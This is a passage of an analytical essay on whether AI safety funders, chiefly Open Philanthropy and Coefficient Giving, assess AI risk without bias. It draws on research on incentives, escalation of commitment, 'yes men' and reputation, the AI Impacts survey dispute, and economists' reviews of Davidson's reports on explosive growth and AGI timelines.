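Funders of AI safety might reason more carefully than students because they are deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. *Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested whether higher stakes reduce error in an experiment with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students worked on well-known problems that most people get wrong. One problem supposes that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The correct answer is about 8%, but most people guess far too high because they forget how rare the disease is.

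Each student first did one kind of problem for no reward, then another kind for which some could earn $1.30 and others $130, more than a typical month's income. Students offered the larger sum spent about 40% longer on the problems but made almost as many mistakes, with error rates still between 40% and 90% depending on the problem. The larger reward led to a statistically significant improvement on only one of the six tasks, a set of questions with a tempting wrong answer, and that improvement was small. Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small reward and by another 25% with the large one.

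The students had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, so the experiment measured difficulty and effort rather than bias towards a cause they supported. They also worked alone, whereas a foundation can spend months on a question and hire a statistician. But the results are a reason not to assume that a funder must have thought correctly about AI risk just because the stakes are high.

The closest evidence about professionals comes from international development. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The participants estimated how much a hypothetical cash-transfer or school-meals programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw the results of two more studies of the programme and could revise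 their estimates. Vivalt and Coville chose at random whether the new results included one that was better than the participant expected or one that was worse, and by the same amount. They measured the response as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new evidence − old estimate)

A k of 0 means the participant ignored the new evidence, and a k of 1 means they adopted it completely. An unbiased person should have the same k for good and bad news of equal quality. The participants gave more weight to good news, with a k about 0.17 higher than for bad news when extreme answers were left out. Among only those whose k was between 0 and 1, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

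Participants also paid too little attention to how precise each study was. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased person with the same starting view would expect 4.1. The biased person would also be overconfident, because their range of likely values would be about 31% narrower. The officials began with higher expectations than the researchers and were surer of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups. Research training doesn't seem to have protected people from bias, though the samples were too small to detect modest differences.

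None of the participants had a personal stake in the hypothetical programmes, and nobody paid them for accurate answers. A funder that had spent ten years on one of the programmes might be more biased, while one that would suffer from a mistake might be less so. The results were more encouraging in another part of the study, where participants divided a small sum between real programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw larger estimated benefits from cash transfers gave about 7 percentage points more to them. Those who saw less precise estimates gave about 8 points less to cash transfers and 6 points more to further research.

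Public officials also sometimes want this kind of evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) found that 764 mayors and other municipal officials in Brazil were, on average, willing to give up raffle tickets the researchers had given them to learn the results of impact evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. These officials seem to have been more interested in effectiveness than the ordinary donors in Metzger and Günther's experiments, perhaps because their job, like a grantmaker's, involved choosing between policies.

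### Past spending

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because you chose it and have already spent money on it. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money achieved little, while another investment might still prove the original decision right.

The best-known evidence is Staw's (1976) *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who invests in part of a company, learns how the investment turned out and then decides how much more to put in. Some students made the first decision themselves, and others inherited it. Students put the most additional money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly.

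Other researchers have only partly replicated this result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2021 and a mixed one in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Researchers who pooled many studies of escalation still found that personal responsibility increases it, but as one influence among many. By the time Brockner (1992) reviewed the subject, others had criticised Staw's explanation that people continue in order to justify themselves. People may also continue because stopping makes a loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of avoiding it.

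Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether somebody is escalating or just persevering. In 2008 the American government promised $85 billion to the insurer AIG, then increased its support to $172 billion as new problems appeared. Researchers have used this as an example of possible escalation because nobody knew at the time whether AIG could repay the money, though the government eventually made a profit.

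The same difficulty arises with AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger explained that better AI systems had made practical safety experiments easier, so the main obstacles were now money and talent. This is a reason to spend more even for a funder who had never made an AI grant. Calling the increase escalation would require evidence that the earlier grants had failed or the danger had turned out to be smaller, and that the funder had responded by spending more.

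Evidence of either kind is rare, because most of the feedback funders receive, like the forecasts Open Philanthropy scored, is about how grantees are doing. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student-run side project that trained five people in its first cohort. The project became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant would look equally successful whether AI risk is large or small, because the programme would have trained the same people, though their jobs would matter less if the risk is small.

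Organisations can weaken the influence of past decisions by having different people make the later ones. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). Coefficient Giving has made a similar change, apparently for other reasons. At the start of 2025, Berger had only recently become its sole chief executive, and the rest of its leadership team had been in their jobs for less than six months. The new leaders have less reason than their predecessors to defend the grants of 2015 to 2020, but Moskovitz and Tuna have funded the programme since it began.

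### Identity

Coefficient Giving writes that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, when very few philanthropists were thinking about the subject. An organisation that credits itself with starting a field would find it harder to conclude that the field is unimportant than that one of its grants was a mistake.

People who identify with a danger may not welcome evidence that it is smaller. A study summarised in The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* found that people who strongly believed in man-made climate change and favoured an international agreement changed their minds much more after learning that warming would probably be worse than expected than after learning that it would be milder. Other participants showed the opposite pattern. If funders of AI safety resemble the strong believers, they will take alarming evidence more seriously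 than reassuring evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder puts the risk at 15%. It moves its estimate 40% of the way towards any study that gives a higher figure, but only 20% of the way towards one that gives a lower figure. Two equally good studies then appear together, one giving 25% and the other 5%. An even-handed reader would stay at 15%, but this funder goes up four points and down two, to 17%. If such pairs kept appearing, its estimate would settle at about 18%. An error of that size would waste little money, as the earlier example of a divided budget showed. If every new study gave 5%, the funder would come down to about 6% after ten studies, while a reader who moved 40% of the way each time would get there after five.

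In this example, identity delays acceptance of the truth more than it prevents it, as long as good studies keep appearing. But nobody can run ten good studies of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The few serious estimates come from people who know one another's work, and a biased reader can find fault with any of them.

The climate results don't prove that identity caused the difference. Strong believers may have had good grounds for their view, and it is reasonable to doubt a surprising claim that conflicts with a lot of other evidence. Kunda notes that psychologists made this objection to earlier research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s. People also update unevenly about facts that are neither good nor bad news for them. A foundation can be one-sided without anyone on its staff reasoning badly, because people who think AI is harmless seldom apply to work on AI safety.

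Identity can also favour accuracy. Effective altruists admire people who change their minds in response to evidence, so a grantmaker who revises an estimate may gain respect from the people whose opinion she values most. An Open Philanthropy official wrote in 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk. Some critics were unconvinced, and one wrote that Open Philanthropy had an intellectual monoculture despite its talk of valuing independent thinkers, and that people close to it felt pressure to stay in line. Both claims could be true, because a foundation can fund outsiders who disagree with it while its own staff mostly agree.

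### Reputation, and what Good Ventures stopped funding

A funder that has publicly warned about AI risk has a reason to keep its estimate high, because withdrawing the warning would be embarrassing. But in 2024 reputational concerns led Open Philanthropy's main donors to support a narrower range of work on AI risk, and some of the people most worried about that risk lost funding.

Until 2024, Good Ventures had approved almost every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. That year it stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems might be sentient and support for the rationalist community, a network of people interested in improving their reasoning, who had produced much of the early thinking about AI risk. It also told Open Philanthropy that Good Ventures was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

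Moskovitz disliked the suggestion that he was only worried about public relations. He said in comments that year that controversial grants also used up his attention, energy and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He also wanted other wealthy donors to enter the field, so that less of it would depend on him. Staff at Open Philanthropy made a similar argument. The official who defended its record on disagreement wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists, who had given tens of millions of dollars in the past year to organisations working on catastrophic risks. Some of that money had gone to groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

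The most detailed criticism came from the head of an organisation that could no longer get this funding. He thought it was misleading to say that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from certain cause areas. In his view, it had blacklisted loosely defined ideas and associations, so a group connected with them could lose support even for good work on something else. He also argued that other donors were a poor substitute, because they rejected most of the grants Open Philanthropy suggested. He estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. The official denied this, especially for his own team, which worked on AI governance and policy. He said that conservative policy work was short of good projects rather than money, but the critic disagreed with that too.

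The critic's most important claim was that, because Open Philanthropy's staff had to stay on good terms with Good Ventures, their estimates of how much good a grant would do were likely to be worst where the donors had strong feelings about reputation. This fits the finding that people tend to move towards the known views of an audience, but he gave no examples of estimates that had changed for this reason. The practice of referring grants to other donors is some evidence against him. A grantmaker who tells another donor that a project is excellent, although Good Ventures won't fund it, has kept her estimate separate from her main donor's wishes. This is harder when no other donor is likely to fund the project, because she then has little reason to evaluate it.

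Nothing in this dispute shows that Good Ventures had come to think AI was less dangerous. It continued to pay for most of Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety, which soon grew. But the critic's list of groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy money included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. He believed Open Philanthropy now avoided people who might say something strange or controversial. Another critic, who worked on policy and was more tolerant of political caution, claimed Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain people who wanted to explain the danger of AI bluntly to policymakers. This critic accepted that some of those people had been inexperienced and that the problem had become less severe.

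Someone who predicts that AI may kill everyone risks looking foolish or fanatical, and a foundation that funds such people shares the risk. Politicians may refuse to meet the foundation. Smith reported that people in the industry already attack Open Philanthropy over its links to effective altruism. Alarming opinions may also make recruitment harder. Coefficient Giving competes for staff with AI companies that can pay safety researchers millions of dollars a year, and some candidates think the two kinds of job are about equally useful.

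Reputation therefore pushes a funder away from both very low and very high estimates. If Coefficient Giving announced that the risk was 1%, people would ask why it had spent so much on the problem. If it said 90%, they would ask why it was paying for fellowships and research rather than demanding an immediate halt to AI development. Its present strategy, which Berger describes as spreading its bets and supporting work that looks useful in many different futures, makes most sense if the risk is substantial but uncertain. That view may well be correct, but it is also the least embarrassing one for Coefficient Giving to hold.

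The pressure may affect what funders say more than what they believe. A grantmaker can privately think that the danger is extreme and still prefer a moderate spokesman because politicians will listen to him. The official at Open Philanthropy wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity with inadequate precautions, and that people in his field criticised them too rarely.

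### Ties to Anthropic

Some critics think Open Philanthropy was too gentle with one of these companies, Anthropic, because its leaders had friends there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and directed much of its work on AI, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In its public account of a 2017 grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed that the two were engaged. It also disclosed that her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

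People have also moved between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, and Carlsmith joined after leaving Open Philanthropy later that year. Berger mentions in his annual letter that his wife became a research manager at MATS, a grantee, in December 2025.

The main financial tie was Moskovitz's investment, which he and Tuna have since moved into a non-profit vehicle. But selling or giving away shares doesn't end a friendship or a marriage. One critic repeated a remark by Bryan Caplan that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Disclosure helps outsiders judge the funder's decisions, but it doesn't make it easier for a grantmaker to conclude that a friend's company is doing harm.

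These ties give people little reason to underestimate AI risk in general, since Anthropic's founders also say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But they do give people a reason to avoid concluding that Anthropic itself is making the danger worse and should stop. A funder could correctly estimate AI risk at 15% and still avoid asking how much of that risk comes from a company run by friends.

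Clear evidence that this has happened is hard to find. The critic who accused Open Philanthropy of excessive concern for its reputation thought that it tolerated mild criticism of Anthropic but would be less tolerant of a grantee who told the company to stop, though he admitted that he was speculating. The official replied that organisations Open Philanthropy had supported regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose. Anthropic was presumably one of those companies, but it is easier to propose a rule for every company to one's friends than to demand that their own company close.

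## Can a truth-seeking funder get the truth from people it pays?

A funder free of every bias described so far could still hear mostly agreement. It learns about AI risk from staff and grantees, who know that it will decide whether to promote them or renew their grants. It can't check their estimates against the facts, and the obvious alternative is to compare them with what it already believes. Economists have explained how this leads people to adjust their reports to fit the funder's beliefs, even when nobody wants a particular answer. A funder may also hear agreement because it picks grantees who already think as it does, but the problem would arise even if it picked them at random.

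### Why employees agree with their employers

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor evaluates their work subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know some number X and has her own rough estimate, B. An employee can produce an estimate, S, which becomes more accurate the harder he works. If these two estimates are all anyone will ever learn about X, the boss can only reward the employee according to how close S is to B.

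This arrangement works as long as the employee doesn't know B. Both estimates scatter around the true value, X, so his best guess at the boss's estimate is his best guess at X, and he does well by working hard and reporting honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his research points to a risk of 5% and he hears that the boss's estimate is 15%. Although the boss wants only accuracy and effort, he can earn the full reward by reporting 15%, which requires no research and leaves out what he found.

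Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay. A fixed salary gives the employee no reason to flatter the boss, though it also gives him less reason to work. A long grant without conditions affects a researcher in a similar way. Prendergast also expected the problem to concentrate decisions at the top, presumably because a boss who can't rely on reports gains less from delegating.

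Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that employers can get both hard work and truthful reports by using "integrity contracts." A foundation would probably struggle to write one, because the rewards that matter most to a researcher are the next grant, the next job and recommendations to other funders, and foundations rarely tie these to a formula in advance.

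Hanson thinks Prendergast's model leaves out something important about real yes-men. In the model, a boss should hide her opinion as long as possible and often stop employees from comparing their estimates, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own bosses will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A manager in that position would try to look open to dissent while quietly suppressing it. Hanson offers no data, and one reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in their own workplaces.

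Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, explain why people follow or defy instructions. People often follow an instruction against their own evidence because the instruction contains information. But when only they know how good their evidence is, they may defy the instruction to appear talented. By this logic, an ambitious young analyst might gain more from attacking a funder's risk estimate than from writing another report that confirms it.

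An AI safety funder can't follow the advice to hide its opinion. Beckstead published the Future Fund's 15% estimate in the same announcement that invited people to dispute it, and anyone can infer from Coefficient Giving's grants that it thinks the risk is substantial. Outsiders are right to ask funders to publish their reasoning, but when funders do, every grantee learns which answer they would find easiest to believe.

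### When a low estimate looks like bad work

A researcher can lose by disagreeing even if the funder has no pay scheme and only wants to know whom to trust. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models this problem for news. A reader who doesn't know how reliable a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what he expected. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs. This can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

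The same reasoning applies to a funder and its researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that AI risk is high rather than low. Half of the researchers it might hire are competent and get the answer right 90% of the time. The other half guess and are right 50% of the time. The funder can't tell them apart, and each researcher reports either "high" or "low".

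A competent researcher reports "high" if the risk is high and she gets it right, or if it is low and she gets it wrong. The chance of this, by the funder's own lights, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a guesser it is 0.5. So after a report of "high", the funder's credence that the author is competent rises from 50% to

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 60%

A competent researcher reports "low" with a chance of 0.26, so after a report of "low" the credence falls to

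0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 34%

The funder is reasoning correctly here. It believes the risk is probably high, so it expects competent people to say so more often than guessers do, and a "low" report therefore lowers the author's standing. The report is still useful to the funder, whose credence in high risk should fall from 80% to about 63%.

The size of the penalty depends on how confident the funder was beforehand:

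| Funder's credence that the risk is high | Credence that the author is competent after "high" | Credence that the author is competent after "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

An undecided funder penalises neither alarming nor reassuring reports. A sceptical funder penalises alarming reports just as a worried funder penalises reassuring ones, so an AI company that thinks its products are safe would have the same trouble hearing about danger from its staff.

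Researchers who understand this may start to adjust their reports. In the example, 62% of reports will be "high" if everyone is honest. If half of the researchers who find "low" report "high" instead, the share rises to 81%. A funder that took one of these "high" reports at face value would raise its credence to 90%, when the correct figure is 84%. If all of the researchers who find "low" reported "high", the reports would contain no information about the risk or about their authors, so the funder would waste its money and the researchers would gain no reputation from agreeing.

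Reporting "low" damages newcomers' reputations the most. If the funder already considers a researcher 95% likely to be competent, that estimate falls only to about 91% after the researcher reports "low", while for an unknown researcher it falls from 50% to 34%. A funder may therefore hear disagreement mainly from people with secure reputations and mistakenly conclude that anyone can speak freely.

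The example depends on guessers choosing at random. Someone who doesn't know the answer might instead write "high" because it is safe. If guessers wrote "high" more than 74% of the time, they would agree with the funder more often than competent researchers do, and a report of "low" would raise its author's standing. This would favour Kim and Ryu's no-men. A hasty literature review probably repeats the accepted figure, but people who know little about AI also confidently dismiss the danger, so a funder can't assume that dissent shows skill.

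### How a funder could make honesty pay

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when the audience gets independent evidence about the truth. In the invented example, suppose everyone later learns whether the risk was high or low. The funder would then put the chance that a researcher is competent at 64% if the researcher was right and 17% if they were wrong, whichever answer they gave.

A competent researcher who began with the funder's 80% estimate that the risk is high, and then found evidence that it is low, should now think there is a 69% chance that it is low. If the truth comes out, she can expect the funder to rate her, on average, about 50% likely to be competent for an honest report and about 31% for writing "high". Honesty is in her interest as long as she thinks the truth has at least a 58% chance of coming out before the funder decides on her next grant.

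That condition is easy to meet for a forecast of whether an AI system will pass a certain test by next year, but almost impossible to meet for an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2070. A funder that asked both kinds of question could at least be slower to doubt surprising long-term claims from people with good short-term records.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. Competition among funders might help in a different way, since a researcher who loses standing with a worried funder would gain it with a sceptical one. But a philanthropist who thinks AI risk is low has little reason to fund research on it.

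A funder can also judge the method instead of the answer. Suppose a reviewer reads each report with the conclusion removed, and approves the work of 90% of competent researchers and 20% of guessers. Approval alone raises the funder's credence that the author is competent from 50% to 82%. Reading the conclusion then moves it to 87% if the estimate is "high" and 70% if it is "low". An author who reports "low" still ends up with a worse reputation than one who reports "high", but a better one than she started with. To remove the difference entirely, the funder would have to decide on the author's next grant before reading the conclusion. Some scientific journals do something similar when they accept a study based on its plan, before the results exist.

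This remedy works best where researchers agree on what good work looks like, and people who estimate AI risk do not agree on that. A critic may reach an unwelcome estimate because she rejects the funder's method, and a reviewer who shares that method will then mark her down for using a different one.

### "Democratising Risk"

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Carla Zoe Cremer recalls that by 2021 she and fellow researcher Luke Kemp had come to think much of the methodology in existential risk research "made no sense". Effective altruists funded and led the field and made up much of its staff, and she had found it "rather exhausting" to disagree with their core assumptions. She and Kemp tried to publish a paper, "Democratising Risk", hoping that criticism would make room for other approaches.

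Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described his own experience of effective altruism to Jones and Klemperer in November 2022, in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*. He had joined the movement in Australia in 2017 but drifted away because people became defensive when he criticised its best-known texts. By the end of 2018 he felt "more or less forced" to return, because effective altruists were the main funders of work on catastrophic risk and their way of thinking dominated it. He objected that they studied each hazard separately and neglected how one disaster can set off another.

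Cremer and Kemp also proposed reforms to the movement, but Jones and Klemperer write that its leaders ignored the proposals. Kemp blamed deference, saying that most members trusted what happened at Open Philanthropy and similar bodies and didn't demand transparency or democratic control. But a funder could want accurate risk estimates and still reject these reforms, if it doubted that a vote would produce such estimates.

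Kemp saw no comparable alternative for someone who studied catastrophic risk and rejected the main funders' approach, whereas a researcher who fails to convince one newspaper's readers can write for another. In those conditions, a critic could do badly even if no funder wished to punish criticism. The funder would only need to find the criticism unconvincing and conclude that the critic wasn't very good.

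The funder may also be right to decline, since critical papers are sometimes poor and it shouldn't support weak work. Outsiders can't tell whether readers received a paper coldly because they disliked its conclusion or because they found real flaws in its argument. The readers may not know either, because thinking a conclusion is false is a legitimate reason to suspect a flaw. The best check would be whether the same readers accept equally loose arguments for conclusions they share.

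In the interview, Kemp complained of defensiveness and neglected reforms but didn't describe losing a grant over the paper. He also praised GiveWell and thought effective altruism might have done more good than harm. His harshest charge was that billionaires fund the academics who best amplify their own ideology and interests. He was sure that billionaires would never have backed William MacAskill, the philosopher who became the movement's public face, if he had argued for less economic growth and for moratoriums on facial recognition and autonomous weapons. Nobody can test this, but Tallinn's support for speed limits and off-switches shows that at least one large donor will pay for proposals to restrain AI.

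Others have since described a fear of speaking out. After FTX collapsed, a group of effective altruists published a long critique of the movement. They wrote that many people probably agreed with much of it but had kept quiet because saying so would endanger their careers and chances of future funding. Another critic used throwaway accounts to question Open Philanthropy's grants, and pointed to the strange dynamics of a close community whose members keep meeting at the same events.

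Such testimony is hard to weigh because people who keep quiet leave no record. The group could not show how many silent supporters it had, and people can sincerely overestimate the danger of speaking out. Against this testimony, Open Philanthropy's official said it had funded dissenters, and outside reviewers told it that they disagreed. But established experts risk much less by dissenting than junior researchers do.

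A mistaken fear can also distort what a funder hears. If a researcher wrongly believes that she would lose a grant for submitting a low estimate, she won't submit one, and the funder will never get the chance to prove her wrong. It can truthfully say it has never punished anyone for a low estimate, but that won't reassure her if she has never seen anyone submit one. She would learn more from the names of a few critics whose grants it had renewed.

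### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

A grantee can also affect an estimate through its choice of questions. AI Impacts, a research organisation partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, published its third survey of AI researchers in January 2024. It had invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected the organisation's ties to effective altruism had influenced how it framed the questions.

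Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. That assumption can change their estimates. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. She would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine will be built, although she puts the overall chance of disaster from it at 5%.

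Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that its questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it or what the AI would be able to do.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised how AI Impacts chose the people it surveyed. It had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Only about 14% of those invited replied. If only a quarter of the others would have answered 5% or more (an invented figure), the share among everyone invited would be less than 30% instead of half. The share could also be higher than half, since nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think.

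Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it was important to know whether AI researchers worry about extinction, and at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts had invited people from more conferences than before to address earlier complaints about low numbers. She admitted it was "probably hard to head off" the objection that her organisation belonged to the effective altruism movement. But she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed.

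Grace's article is some evidence that a grantee can argue against its funder's premises. It is weaker evidence about less established researchers, who would be taking a bigger risk. It also doesn't answer Dietterich's point about the questions, because someone who knows the counterarguments well can still write a question that assumes too much.

Each of the specific complaints would be just as serious if a government had paid for the survey. The funding link gives readers a reason to look for slanted questions and a skewed sample, but they have to find these in the survey itself. To show that the money caused them, a critic would need further evidence, such as drafts that changed after a funder commented, or a survey with a different sponsor in which the same people gave much lower answers to more neutral questions. The critics quoted by Scientific American offered neither.

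The models of yes-men and reputation also fit AI Impacts better than they fit the people who answered its questions. Most respondents' careers presumably didn't depend on effective-altruist funders, so they had little reason to please them. Any pressure from the funders would have had to work through AI Impacts' choices about whom to invite and what to ask. The headline figure also didn't especially support the views of worried funders, since Beckstead's 15% was three times as high, though the two figures measure somewhat different things.

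Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions. He wanted somebody to fund research to assess each risk and benefit properly. That research would cost far more than a survey, and the philanthropists most likely to pay for it already think the risk is high.

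## What did funders do with reviews that disagreed with them?

Around 2021, Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review several long reports its staff had written about the future of AI. Some of the reviewers disagreed sharply, and Open Philanthropy published their objections with the authors' replies, which critics could then quote. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, for example, later contrasted one report's forecast with the verdict of an economist Open Philanthropy had recruited to review it. The authors made some edits in response to the reviews, but their probabilities hardly changed, and people disagree about whether they should have.

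### Could AI make the economy grow ten times faster?

Tom Davidson wrote two of the reports. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he asked whether gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Gross world product now grows by about 3% a year.

It mattered to Open Philanthropy's AI programme whether economists had good grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that AI would speed growth up to 20–30% a year by 2100. If economists had such grounds, her estimate was far too high, but Davidson concluded that they didn't. In a shorter account, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) put the chance of explosive growth driven by AI at 10% or more. He gave human-level AI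 at least a 30% chance of arriving in time, and explosive growth at least a one-in-three chance of following.

His main argument was that AI systems able to do research might restart a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas led to more food, which fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. After about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth there settled at a steady rate. If AI systems could do research, new ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

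Davidson already knew that most experts didn't expect this. In the best survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He gave this limited weight because few of them specialised in such long forecasts, and they were shown only twentieth-century data and weren't asked about unlikely outcomes. He couldn't discount his reviewers in the same way, because they had read his whole case.

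Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, praised the report as balanced and clear but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise had a precedent. Jones replied that the tenfold figure depends on a guess about ancient growth. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. History reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

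He also doubted that even excellent AI would raise overall growth much, because the economy increasingly depends on whatever remains hard to do. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such progress made food cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent. If AI made legal advice equally cheap, people would spend more of their income on things it couldn't speed up, such as crossing town or mending a broken leg. Science might have bottlenecks too, since an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for somebody to build one.

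Davidson and Jones then disagreed about how tight these bottlenecks are. Jones had calculated that if AI did half of all tasks infinitely well, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson thought it would quadruple. A standard way to model the problem is

output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where A is the output of the tasks that AI does, B is the output of the rest, and ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Both A and B start at 1, so output does too. Davidson used ρ = −½. As A grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to nothing, and output rises to (½)^(−2) = 4. To get Jones's answer from this formula, ρ would have to be about −1.7. At 30% growth, an economy quadruples in a little over five years and grows by half in about eighteen months. On either figure, then, automating half of all tasks could produce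 only a short burst of explosive growth, and a longer one would require AI to keep taking over new tasks.

Davidson and Jones each made concessions. Davidson said the point about ratios made him less inclined to rely on the historical argument, and he agreed that resistance from displaced workers could delay growth significantly. Jones said 30% growth would be more plausible if it lasted only about a decade. His concession is important because a decade of such growth before 2100 would presumably meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

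Dietrich Vollrath, another growth economist, went further than Jones. Open Philanthropy asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in every task. He put the chance at about zero for output and perhaps 20% for productivity, meaning the amount produced from a given quantity of labour and equipment.

He thought people would use much of the gain to work less. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, pay would double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 could retire by 35. Spending would also shift towards industries where productivity grew slowly. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one industry and 10% in another, and people want some of both products. The first product becomes so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Overall growth is an average weighted by spending, so it falls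 towards 10%.

Davidson answered that average income worldwide was about a sixth of the American level, so the world economy could grow sixfold before everyone lived like Americans. At 30% a year, that would take about seven years. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument. By the end of their correspondence he was still sure that productivity would reach a limit, but he accepted that the limit might be 100 or 1,000 times today's level and decades or centuries away. That is hard to reconcile with his original answer of about zero. He never gave a new figure, so it is unclear how much his estimate changed.

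Vollrath also complained that the report treated continued acceleration as the normal expectation and left sceptics to explain why it wouldn't happen. He wrote that his daughter had tripled her weight in her first year, and that at that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds by age 18. Davidson said he had meant to treat the two trends evenly, and he edited the abstract. But his main question was still whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss explosive growth, and an economist who doubts that such growth will happen could easily fail to provide one.

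Other reviewers were more favourable. The economist Paul Gaggl found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but doubted it could last much longer. He calculated that growth of 30% a year would give everyone on earth an income of $4 billion within about 46 years, and wondered what purpose further growth would serve.

### How likely was AGI by 2036?

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used very little information to estimate when AGI would arrive. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI.

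A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives one answer. After N failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success at the next attempt at 1/(N + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures in a row was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

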